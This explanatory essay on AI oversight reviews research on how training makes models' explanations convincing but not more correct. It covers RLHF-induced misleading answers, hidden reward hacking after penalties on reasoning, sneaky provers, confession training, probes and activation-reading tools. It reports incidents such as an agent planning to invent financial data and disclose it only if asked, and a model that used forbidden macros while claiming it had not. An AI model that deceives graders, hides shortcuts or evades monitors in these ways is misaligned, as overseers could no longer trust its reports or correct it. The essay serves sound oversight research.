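Bluffing pays unless she catches at least 30% of bluffs. More generally, if she approves a share *h* of honest admissions and a bluff costs *L* points when she catches it, bluffing pays as long as the share she catches is below

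$$\frac{1-h}{1+L}$$

Developers could lower the threshold from 30% to 10% by raising the penalty to 5 points, or by getting her to approve 80% of admissions instead of 40%.

Her average catch rate can be misleading, though. If she catches 90% of bluffs about arithmetic and 10% of bluffs about accounting rules, she might catch half of all bluffs, which looks safe. But arithmetic bluffs earn an average reward of −0.8 and accounting bluffs earn 0.8, so training gets rid of the first kind and encourages the second.

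The agent can learn to bluff without wanting to deceive anyone. Some of its guesses sound confident by chance, and training makes whatever earned points more common. In a simple model, each round of training multiplies the odds of a bluff by *e*^(*kd*), where *d* is the gap between the two average rewards and *k* is the size of the training step. Suppose *k* is 0.1 and the agent starts out bluffing once in 100 attempts. If the reviewer catches 10% of bluffs, the agent bluffs half the time after about 115 rounds. If she catches 25%, the agent still reaches that rate, but it takes about 460 rounds.

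Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Until recently, people mostly argued about these pressures qualitatively.

### More convincing but no more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens in ordinary training, without prompts or data that encourage deception. One small model chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice. Another wrote short programs.

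For the reading questions, the researchers trained reward models on human ratings. They didn't have enough ratings for programming, but they noticed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available. Thirty-five experienced readers and ten engineering and computer science students then judged outputs from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per question, the students had ten minutes per program, and both groups earned more money for correct judgements.

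| Task | Source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Ratings of arguments on this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading | General chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | Two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

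The models' answers were barely more correct after training. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance after training. They still put in as much effort, using the full three minutes on reading questions before and after training and spending slightly longer on the programs afterward.

Before training, the reading model sometimes argued for answer A and ended up defending answer B. After training, its arguments were consistent, its invented evidence was more believable, and its logical errors were subtler. Training also made the programs harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their own tests, and the wrong programs often passed all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear organisation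 made its mistake easy for evaluators to find.

Wen and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment that rewarded true correctness. The model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

Both models had about 7 billion parameters and were far weaker than today's systems. The evaluators were also in a hurry, so the experiment is better evidence about overseers who lack time than about those who lack expertise. But the result is worrying for developers who spot-check a model's answers to see if it has improved, because they may also find wrong answers convincing.

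A simple reading of the model's internal activity could not replace the evaluators either. Researchers had previously used a probe, a small classifier that takes this activity as its input, to detect bad code from a model they had deliberately trained to write it. The probe was almost perfect on that model but not much better than chance on the one whose training had unintentionally taught it to mislead people.

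### The diamond in the vault

Wen and colleagues could measure the damage because they knew the right answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider what developers could do if nobody knew the answers.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the cameras will show after each possible action and chooses actions for which the predicted footage looks good. But a thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. People watching the screen would still see a diamond, while the AI's internal activity may contain information about the switch because it helps the AI predict what happens next.

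Developers could train a second component, the reporter, to read the AI's internal activity and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They would reward it for matching the answers that people give after watching the video. This training could produce a direct translator, which reports what the AI knows, or a human simulator, which reports what a person would believe after watching the video.

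| What happened | What the camera shows | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it in plain view | Empty stand | No | No | No |
| A thief swapped it for a picture | Diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

When people can judge a case correctly, the two reporters give the same answer and get the same score. If the developers train only on such cases, the scores do not favour the direct translator. If they accidentally include a case like the third with the wrong label, the direct translator loses points for its correct answer.

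Burns and colleagues raised the same worry about a strong model that learns to predict its human teachers' mistakes. Training for approval also gives a human simulator the highest possible reward, because the simulator never gives an answer that its overseer would dispute.

Christiano and colleagues looked for a training method that would produce a direct translator even in the worst case. One person would propose a method, and another would try to think of a case where it would fail. Two of the proposals show why finding such a method is difficult.

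The first is to have AI assistants help people understand what happened in the vault, so that they can label harder cases correctly. A reporter that simulates an unassisted person would then get some of these cases wrong. But the AI may have learned things in training that people couldn't discover even with assistants' help. If a thief exploited one of these, a reporter that simulates an assisted person would miss the theft and still get a perfect score.

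The second proposal is to penalise complicated reporters. People are complicated, so simulating one might be far more complicated than looking up whether the diamond is there. This works if the AI has something like an internal entry for "diamond". But it might represent the vault in terms of atoms, or of concepts that people don't have, and translating these into human terms could be more complicated than simulating a person. The translation could keep getting more complicated as the AI became more sophisticated, but simulating a person would not, so the penalty would eventually favour the human simulator.

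These counterexamples only have to be conceivable, so they show that neither method is guaranteed to work, but not that either would fail on a real system. Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, reports that no proposal has survived this kind of scrutiny and that some researchers suspect the problem has no solution. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes an attempt to make progress through experiments on existing models instead.

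A partial solution could still be valuable. In his talk *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano argues that recovering what a model knows in the most straightforward cases, where there is little doubt about what it knows or how to describe it to a person, would get developers much of the way towards making powerful AI safe to use.

### When a penalty falls on the reasoning

Developers can also train for acceptable explanations by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task properly) also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run didn't contribute to any model that Google released.

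The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them | 11.2% → 36.4% |

An overseer who only searched the model's reasoning for talk of hacking would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had probably grown. If shortcuts increased by 26%, as the features associated with them did, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46.

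In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run, although it comes from just two runs. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

OpenAI had reported a similar problem in March 2025. *CoT Monitoring* reports that GPT-4o could effectively monitor a stronger model's reasoning for reward hacking. At first, rewarding a model for satisfying such a monitor made it more capable and better behaved. But in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger Zvi explains that with enough of this training, models learned to reason without revealing their intent. He argues that developers should train only on a model's final output and never on the signals they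 use to catch misbehaviour.

This rule seems hard to follow. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for making the same kind of mistake more than once. It warns that developers may misjudge how well current models behave, and that later models could inherit the habit of hiding things if Anthropic starts their training with current models' reasoning. It also acknowledges that Anthropic's risk report doesn't depend much on reasoning traces.

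Penalising a trace doesn't always have this effect. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* notes that in some earlier experiments the reasoning stayed readable under similar pressure. One plausible explanation is that training teaches a model to hide a shortcut only if using the shortcut still increases its reward. Penalising the shortcut in the answer itself removes that reward, whereas a penalty only on mentioning it leaves the reward in place, so the model's easiest option is to keep using the shortcut without mentioning it.

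A made-up explanation would be less likely to earn a high reward if the grader had information about what caused the answer. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) proposes giving the reward model a causal attribution, an estimate of which parts of the input led to the answer, to compare with the explanation. The reward then depends on the accuracy of this estimate, and a model could learn to exploit its errors too. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds that reward hacking persists even when developers supervise every step of the model's reasoning.

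### Training for work that people can check

Wen and colleagues got a more honest model by rewarding correct answers, but this can also make a model's solutions harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics and rewarded only correct answers. The model became very accurate, but it started solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check a solution got slower and made more mistakes.

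Kirchner and colleagues wanted solutions that are legible, meaning that a reader can accept the right ones without being fooled by similar-looking wrong ones. They trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier:

1. Train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. Train the prover to play two roles. The "helpful" prover earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover for incorrect ones that do.
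3. Start again with fresh copies of both models, and add the latest solutions to the verifier's training.

The sneaky prover gives the verifier examples of convincing mistakes. Over several rounds, it needed more and more training to find one. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people got faster and better at checking its work. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and much more often correct. But it was less accurate than a model rewarded only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax, and suggest avoiding it by letting a model reason freely and then write a separate proof for the reader.

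They also trained provers only to convince a verifier, with no reward for being correct. They counted an attack as successful if the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Attacks on verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size kept succeeding until the fourth round. With verifiers ten times larger, no attack succeeded after the initial round within the 8,000 training steps allowed.

The method worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. When the two were the same size, the prover did well at mathematics but its solutions were again hard to follow, perhaps because it could predict the verifier's mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that better settings would have helped, but a human overseer might also be too far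 behind an AI for this training to work.

The method's main limitation is that it needs correct answers to train on, so it doesn't directly apply to tasks that are hard to supervise. It also produces a model that is good at deceiving people, the sneaky prover. In a pilot study, its errors became harder for people to spot, though the study had design flaws. The sneaky prover could help train critics, but its developers would have to keep it under control.

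A solution can be easy to follow without accurately explaining why the AI chose it. This kind of training might help the tax reviewer confirm that every order gets the right tax, but she still wouldn't know why the agent deleted the rounding function.

### Training a model to confess

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data, as Constantin reported in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (2026). A Ukrainian news article, Сизов (2026), *OpenAI спіймав своїх моделей на тому, що вони залишали записки наступникам*, describes one of them. An agent that OpenAI was training as part of its work on GPT-5.6 Sol had to build a financial model but couldn't find the historical data. In a progress summary for its own later use, it wrote that it would probably have to create plausible figures for 2024 and that it should be transparent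 about this only if asked. OpenAI said it had fixed this behaviour.

An overseer could ask a model whether its answer was true, but the model might lie. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried to make a model more likely to admit that it had given a false answer. They wrote 385 factual questions and trained GPT-4.1 on two short conversations about each, one with a correct answer and one with a false answer. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly.

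They tested the trained model on much longer tasks in which its instructions gave it an objective and told it to keep that objective secret. For example, while booking flights for a conference, it had to choose American Airlines even though this cost far more. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of hidden objectives that the model admits to with the share of its admissions that are true. For example, if 97 of 100 models with a hidden objective admit it, and 1 of 100 models without one falsely confesses, the F1 score is 0.98. The trained model averaged 0.98, while the original model always denied having a hidden objective and scored 0. Follow-up questions drew out between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. In three of the four tasks, this didn't change when the instructions gave the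 model an innocent cover story to use.

It is encouraging that practice in admitting simple factual errors carried over to admitting secret objectives that the training never mentioned. But Li and colleagues put the objectives in the model's instructions, so a person who read them could have given the same answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model was a direct translator or a human simulator, or whether a model would confess to a goal that it picked up in training and that nobody wrote down.

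The training also teaches the model to give some false answers so that it has something to admit. It didn't stop the misbehaviour either. The model pursued its secret objectives as successfully as before and evaded an AI monitor just as often, so somebody still has to question the model and act on its answers.

The wording of the question matters too. Li and colleagues learned more from the model by starting with a multiple-choice question than with an open-ended question about its secret objective. Asking whether it had done anything harmful worked worst. This may be partly because some of the objectives weren't obviously harmful, but they also suspect that training on human feedback makes models reluctant to call themselves harmful or unsafe.

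False confessions could become a problem if hidden objectives are rare. Li and colleagues found that between 0% and 1% of models without a hidden objective confessed to having one. If one model in 1,000 had a hidden objective and 1% of the others confessed falsely, about ten out of every eleven confessions would be false, and an overseer would need another way to find the real one.

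## Can looking inside a model confirm its explanation?

Directors who doubt management's summary can ask for the ledgers, the detailed accounts the business kept as it operated. An AI model's closest equivalent is its internal activity. As a language model reads or writes each word, every layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. The model's output comes from these numbers, so whatever led the online shop's agent to delete the old rounding function should have left some sign in them, even if the agent gave a different reason in its note.

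But accountants know how to read a ledger, while nobody designed activations for people to read. Directors are also entitled to see the company's books, whereas a shop that rents an AI model over the internet normally can't see the model's activations. The developer can see them, and so can anyone who runs a model with public weights.

### Testing for one concept

A probe looks for a single concept in a model's activations. A simple one takes four steps to build, here for cheating on coding tasks:

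1. Collect examples of cheating and examples of honest work.
2. Record the model's activations on each example and average them within each group.
3. Subtract the honest average from the cheating average. The result is a direction that points from honest work towards cheating.
4. To score a new activation, multiply each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction, and add up the results.

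Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose each has only two. If the honest average is (1, 2) and the cheating average is (4, 3), the direction is (3, 1). The honest average scores 5 and the cheating average scores 15, so a developer might set the alarm at 10. A new activation of (3, 3) scores 3 × 3 + 1 × 3 = 12 and triggers the alarm.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes finding a signal for cheating this way, using simple made-up pieces of code. To see what the signal meant, the researchers looked for internet text that activated it strongly. One result was a passage about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during a speed test. Probes for the signal caught cheating that AI monitors missed when they read the models' reasoning traces. Probes also take little extra computation, because the model computes its activations anyway.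 According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind both published papers in January on making probes practical for detecting misuse.

A probe can show that a concept is present without showing that the model acted on it. If a probe for failing tests activates while the tax agent is working, the agent may just have read a failing test. Probes can also fail on unfamiliar cases, as a probe for bad code did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Goodfire reports that its probes generalize well beyond their training examples, but it sells interpretability tools and so has an interest in that result.

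Researchers can also find meaning where there is none. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that probes and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for untrained networks, whose numbers are still random. Researchers can guard against this by running the same method on an untrained network. If it finds "cheating" there too, the original finding is little evidence that the trained model cheated.

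### How a model adds 36 and 59

Tracing goes further than a probe by following the route from a question to an answer. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a method that works roughly like this:

1. Break the model's activations into features, which are patterns that tend to stand for something recognisable, such as "a number ending in 6".
2. For one question, estimate how strongly each feature affects later features and the answer.
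3. Drop the weak connections, which leaves a diagram of the main routes, called an attribution graph.
4. Suppress or strengthen some features in the model and see whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts.

Anthropic's researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku to study how it adds 36 and 59. They found that it did two calculations in parallel. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other worked out only the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95.

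When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. A reader would have no reason to doubt this explanation, but it does not describe how the model computed the answer.

The model could learn to explain addition from the many explanations people have written, but to do addition it had to learn a method that worked inside its own network. Nothing in that process required the explanation to match the method, so the model need not have been hiding anything. The tax agent's note about accounting practice could have a similar origin, because programmers often write such notes.

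Tracing gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the questions they tried, and even a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of human work. They also built their diagrams from a simplified replacement for parts of the model, which could leave out something important. A reviewer couldn't have traced an agent's work on 3,000 lines of code this way.

### Turning activations into sentences

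Looking inside a model would be easier if a tool could write out in English what an activation contains. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from two copies of the model being studied. The first copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second produces a reconstruction of the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the first copy when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the reward doesn't depend on whether a person likes the description.

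The researchers measured success as

$$1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the rebuilt activation}}{\text{average squared error of guessing the average activation}}$$

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the rebuilt activations have an error of 3, the score is 0.7. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the two copies had developed a private code. They reworded descriptions, as researchers do with reasoning traces, shuffled the order of their points, and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

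The descriptions helped explain a suspicious case before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem using a software tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and never mentioned the conflict.

The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then returned to that answer. References to deception appeared only as it gave the answer. The researchers took these to mean that it had noticed the discrepancy, and they saw no sign that it had planned to deceive anyone by covering it up. An attribution graph supported the main part of this account, showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem and outweighed the tool's result.

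In a case that looked worse, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a type of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its code saying it hadn't. The descriptions suggested that it was thinking about how to mislead whoever graded the work, though it hadn't written this anywhere.

But the descriptions also contain many false details. One description of a text about Korean historical records referred to a famous chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust general themes more than details, and trust claims more when they recur over several neighbouring words. They based these rules on claims about the text the model was reading, which anyone can check. The rules may be less reliable for claims about what the model was thinking, which is what an overseer most wants to know.

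Simpler tools, such as Anthropic's J-lens, list single words for the concepts a model represents partway through its layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, 2026) report that an improved version more reliably shows the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning. A list of words is harder to embellish than a paragraph, but the overseer has to guess how the words fit together.

### Can a model report its own activity?

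None of these tools would be needed if models could accurately describe their own activations. The difficulty in testing this is that a model can make up a convincing description, having read plenty of human ones. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, got around it by planting something for the model to find. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes the procedure:

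1. Record the model's activations as it reads text in capital letters, and subtract its activations for an ordinary text. The difference represents "all caps".
2. Tell the model that researchers may plant a thought in its activations.
3. Add the difference to its activations and ask whether it notices anything.
4. Repeat the question without adding anything, to count false alarms.

Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes answered that it noticed a planted thought related to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything that could have given the concept away. Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the planted concept about 20% of the time, even when Lindsey used the layer and strength that worked best. The models often added details about what the thought was like, which he couldn't verify.

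Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a variety of prompts. The ability seems to come mostly from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Models may also be able to do more than they normally show, since detection improved by about 50% when the researchers removed the internal signals associated with refusing requests, and by about 75% with an adjustment trained for the purpose.

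Suppose researchers plant a thought in a model half the time, and the model detects 20% of planted thoughts and never raises a false alarm. If it reports a thought, researchers can be sure one was planted. If it reports nothing, the chance that one was planted falls only from 50% to 44%. An overseer could therefore take the model's reports seriously but would learn very little when it reports nothing.

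Even when a model detects that something is wrong, its report may not identify the problem. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with large open-source models. The models could detect that something unusual had happened but could not reliably identify the planted concept, and tended to make up common, concrete ones instead.

In another experiment, which is closer to explaining a past action, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into Opus 4.1's answer. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But when he also planted the concept of bread in the activations from before that answer, the model accepted the word as its own choice. It apparently used its earlier activations to judge what it had meant to write, as a faithful explanation would require. The explanation was still wrong, because Lindsey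 had put the word there.

Planting a thought is unlike anything in normal use, so these rates may not apply to an agent explaining why it deleted a function. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and says it still usually fails. He also suggests that models with better insight into themselves might become better at deceiving people.

### Assistants that explain other models

People couldn't examine a large model neuron by neuron even if each one were easy to understand. Llama 3.1 70B, a medium-sized model by current standards, has about 2.3 million neurons. The research organisation Transluce wants AI assistants to do this work. Schwettmann (2025) explains in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that these assistants don't need to be brilliant at everything if they have enough training data on overseeing other models.

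In 2024, Dami Choi and colleagues at Transluce trained an assistant to describe what makes a neuron active. The assistant reads text that activates the neuron and proposes several descriptions. A second model reads each description and predicts how active the neuron will be on other words. Descriptions score higher when the predictions are closer to the neuron's measured activity, and the assistant trains on the highest-scoring ones.

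Here is an invented neuron with two possible descriptions:

| Word | Measured activity | Prediction from "words about money" | Prediction from "money returned to a customer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| rebate | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| price | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| salary | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| river | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A common score is the correlation between predicted and measured activity, which is 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly. The first description scores 0.36 and the second 0.98. Both sound reasonable, so someone reading them without the measurements might well choose the wrong one.

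An assistant based on an 8-billion-parameter model wrote better descriptions than GPT-4, which was probably far larger. This suggests that overseers don't need a system as capable as the one they are supervising. A small assistant with one narrow job may also be less likely to have aims of its own.

But the overseer is still relying on an AI's account, like directors who have obtained ledgers they can't read and hired a translator whose work they can't check by reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool also starts as a copy of the model it describes, so it might share that model's blind spots.

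### Checking the account by its predictions

An overseer can test an explanation of a model without trusting the AI that wrote it, because a correct explanation should predict things the overseer can measure, including what the model will do after someone changes its activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 instructions that mentioned a reward for even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This made the model much more likely to give an odd number, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. The edit didn't name any number, so it probably altered something the model was using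 to choose its answer.

Such tests don't always succeed. In another, descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit". Editing them to refer to a mouse changed the rhyme about half the time.

The same approach can test claims about a model's beliefs. Descriptions of Opus 4.6 often suggested that it suspected a safety test, even when its written reasoning showed no suspicion. Nobody can directly check what it believed, but if the descriptions reflected a real suspicion, they should mention it more often during tests than in ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. Both predictions were correct. Among 50 of Anthropic's own coding conversations, the method flagged only two, and both were about designing tests.

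I think this only partly answers the objection. Measurements can show that a description fits typical cases but still miss the case that matters. Suppose the invented neuron almost always responds to refunds but, once in a million words, responds to a phrase that triggers a hidden backdoor. A description that mentioned only refunds would still score almost perfectly. An assistant might also learn to write descriptions that suit the model making the predictions, which is another form of reward hacking.

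A model could also learn to evade the tools, especially if developers train it to avoid triggering them. Lindsey found that models have some control over their activations. When he told them not to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence, the concept was weaker in their activations than when he told them to think about it, but still stronger than normal. The models he tested could not completely suppress a thought on request, but training might make later ones better at it.

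### Where the tools stand in late 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and working out how the parts interact. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now prioritizes work that can improve safety within 18 months. Complete explanations have proved difficult, but translating activations into text is proving tractable, and tools that do this are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on deployed models. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

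Some researchers think the ambitious goal is still achievable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. He believes researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, though he calls this a working hypothesis. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that single neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but helped an auditor find behaviours that somebody had trained into a model and hidden. Even researchers who knew what most neurons respond to would still be far from knowing why a model deleted a function, because that action may involve thousands of neurons at once.

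Anthropic has a practical reason to look inside its models before it can fully explain them. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read only its text may miss more. Lindsey's team says that tools for reading activations are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. If such a tool suggests that the tax agent was thinking about how to get past its reviewer, the developer has good reason to investigate, but the reviewer still needs to test the refunds even when the tool finds nothing.

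## Can people catch mistakes with explanations they only partly follow?

Even if the tax agent's note on its code change were completely honest, it would describe 3,000 lines in a few paragraphs, so the agent would have to leave out almost everything and choose what to keep. A true account of refunds and rounding wouldn't help the reviewer catch a mistake in how the code treats gift cards.

### What a short explanation leaves out

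Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". These explanations are simpler models that imitate the opaque one. If the imitation matched the original in every case, nobody would need the original, so the imitation must differ somewhere, and users may not know where.

Even an imitation that makes the right predictions can give the wrong reasons. Many American courts use a commercial tool called COMPAS to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica imitated COMPAS with a formula that included race, and alleged that the tool depended on race. But age and criminal record correlate with race in these data, so such a formula could predict the tool's scores fairly well even if the tool never used race, which Rudin thinks is entirely possible.

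Rudin recommends using models simple enough to need no separate explanation. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, yet three rules based on age and the number of past crimes predict rearrest about as accurately. This approach works well for tables of meaningful data, but no one has built a model this simple that can write tax software. Rudin's proof also doesn't strictly apply to the agent's note, because the note isn't an imitation of the agent. Still, as in the proof, an account shorter than the process must omit something. Whether the omission does any harm depends on what the reader has to decide.

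A worse problem arises if the reader lacks the concepts that a full account would need. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants, as a way of asking how people could direct an AI as far above them as they are above ants. In one story, the humans are allowed only to give the ants information. They can report where food and predators are but can't explain infectious disease, and a fungus kills many of the ants. In another, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters to kill. The ants have no concept of a farm, so they could never find out what was going on.

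One reply is that overseers need only the facts that bear on their decision. Alice, the imagined chief executive, gets such facts from her AI assistant's briefing each morning. This works only if somebody can put the facts in terms the overseer understands. An ant could benefit from a warning to avoid a certain place without knowing what a fungus is, but no ant could understand a report about the anteater farms, even though the farms matter enormously to ants.

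Conitzer accepts that people could "still usefully weigh in on decisions" if AI becomes only somewhat more capable than the best human experts, but doubts that it will stop there. Overseers today are much closer to this situation than to that of the ants, so researchers can test how well they do.

### Persuasion can look like help

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people for three tasks. In two, people decided whether a beer or book review was positive, and in the third they answered logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted phrases from the review.

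On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. When they also saw an explanation of the answer, they were right 88% of the time, and explanations made no significant difference on the other tasks. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. But on book reviews, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on book reviews unaided, so they may have learned to rely on it less.

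Many earlier studies found that explanations help, but their AI systems were usually much better at the task than the people were. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people scored 51% alone and 75% with the AI, while the AI alone scored 87%. People could have improved their scores just by deferring to the AI more often.

A little algebra shows how this happens. Let *a* be the share of questions the AI gets right, *R* the share of its right answers that people accept, and *W* the share of its wrong answers that they accept. If the question has only two possible answers, people's accuracy is

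$$aR + (1-a)(1-W)$$

Suppose a purely persuasive explanation raises both *R*, the share of the AI's right answers that people accept, and *W*, the share of its wrong answers that they accept, by 10 percentage points. If the AI is right 90% of the time, people's accuracy rises by 8 points, even though they catch fewer mistakes. If it is right half the time, their accuracy doesn't change. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of an overseer whose job is to catch mistakes, and *W* is more informative.

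Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used an AI whose answers were wrong half the time. They gave high school graduates science and mathematics problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from DeepSeek-R1, and paid them for judging correctly whether each answer was right. Their figures for accuracy and for right answers accepted give the last column:

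| What people saw with the question | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning trace | 65% | 52% |
| Answer and the full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But the full trace led to the same overall accuracy as the two-sided explanation, 60.4%, compared with 53.8% for the answer alone. Each group had only 25 people, who each judged four wrong answers, so differences of five or six points in the last column could easily be chance. Even with arguments on both sides, people accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

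An explanation can also lead overseers to give less weight to what they already know. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants had a crucial piece of information and were told that the AI lacked it. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw only its answer, and 81.7% when they also saw extensive reasoning.

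Omissions are especially hard to notice. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in a model's reasoning and found that people's trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's answer. Removing a step hardly affected agreement or trust, perhaps because readers assumed the step was too obvious to mention.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that people accept wrong answers because checking is too much work. They ran five studies with 731 people. In most of the studies, participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

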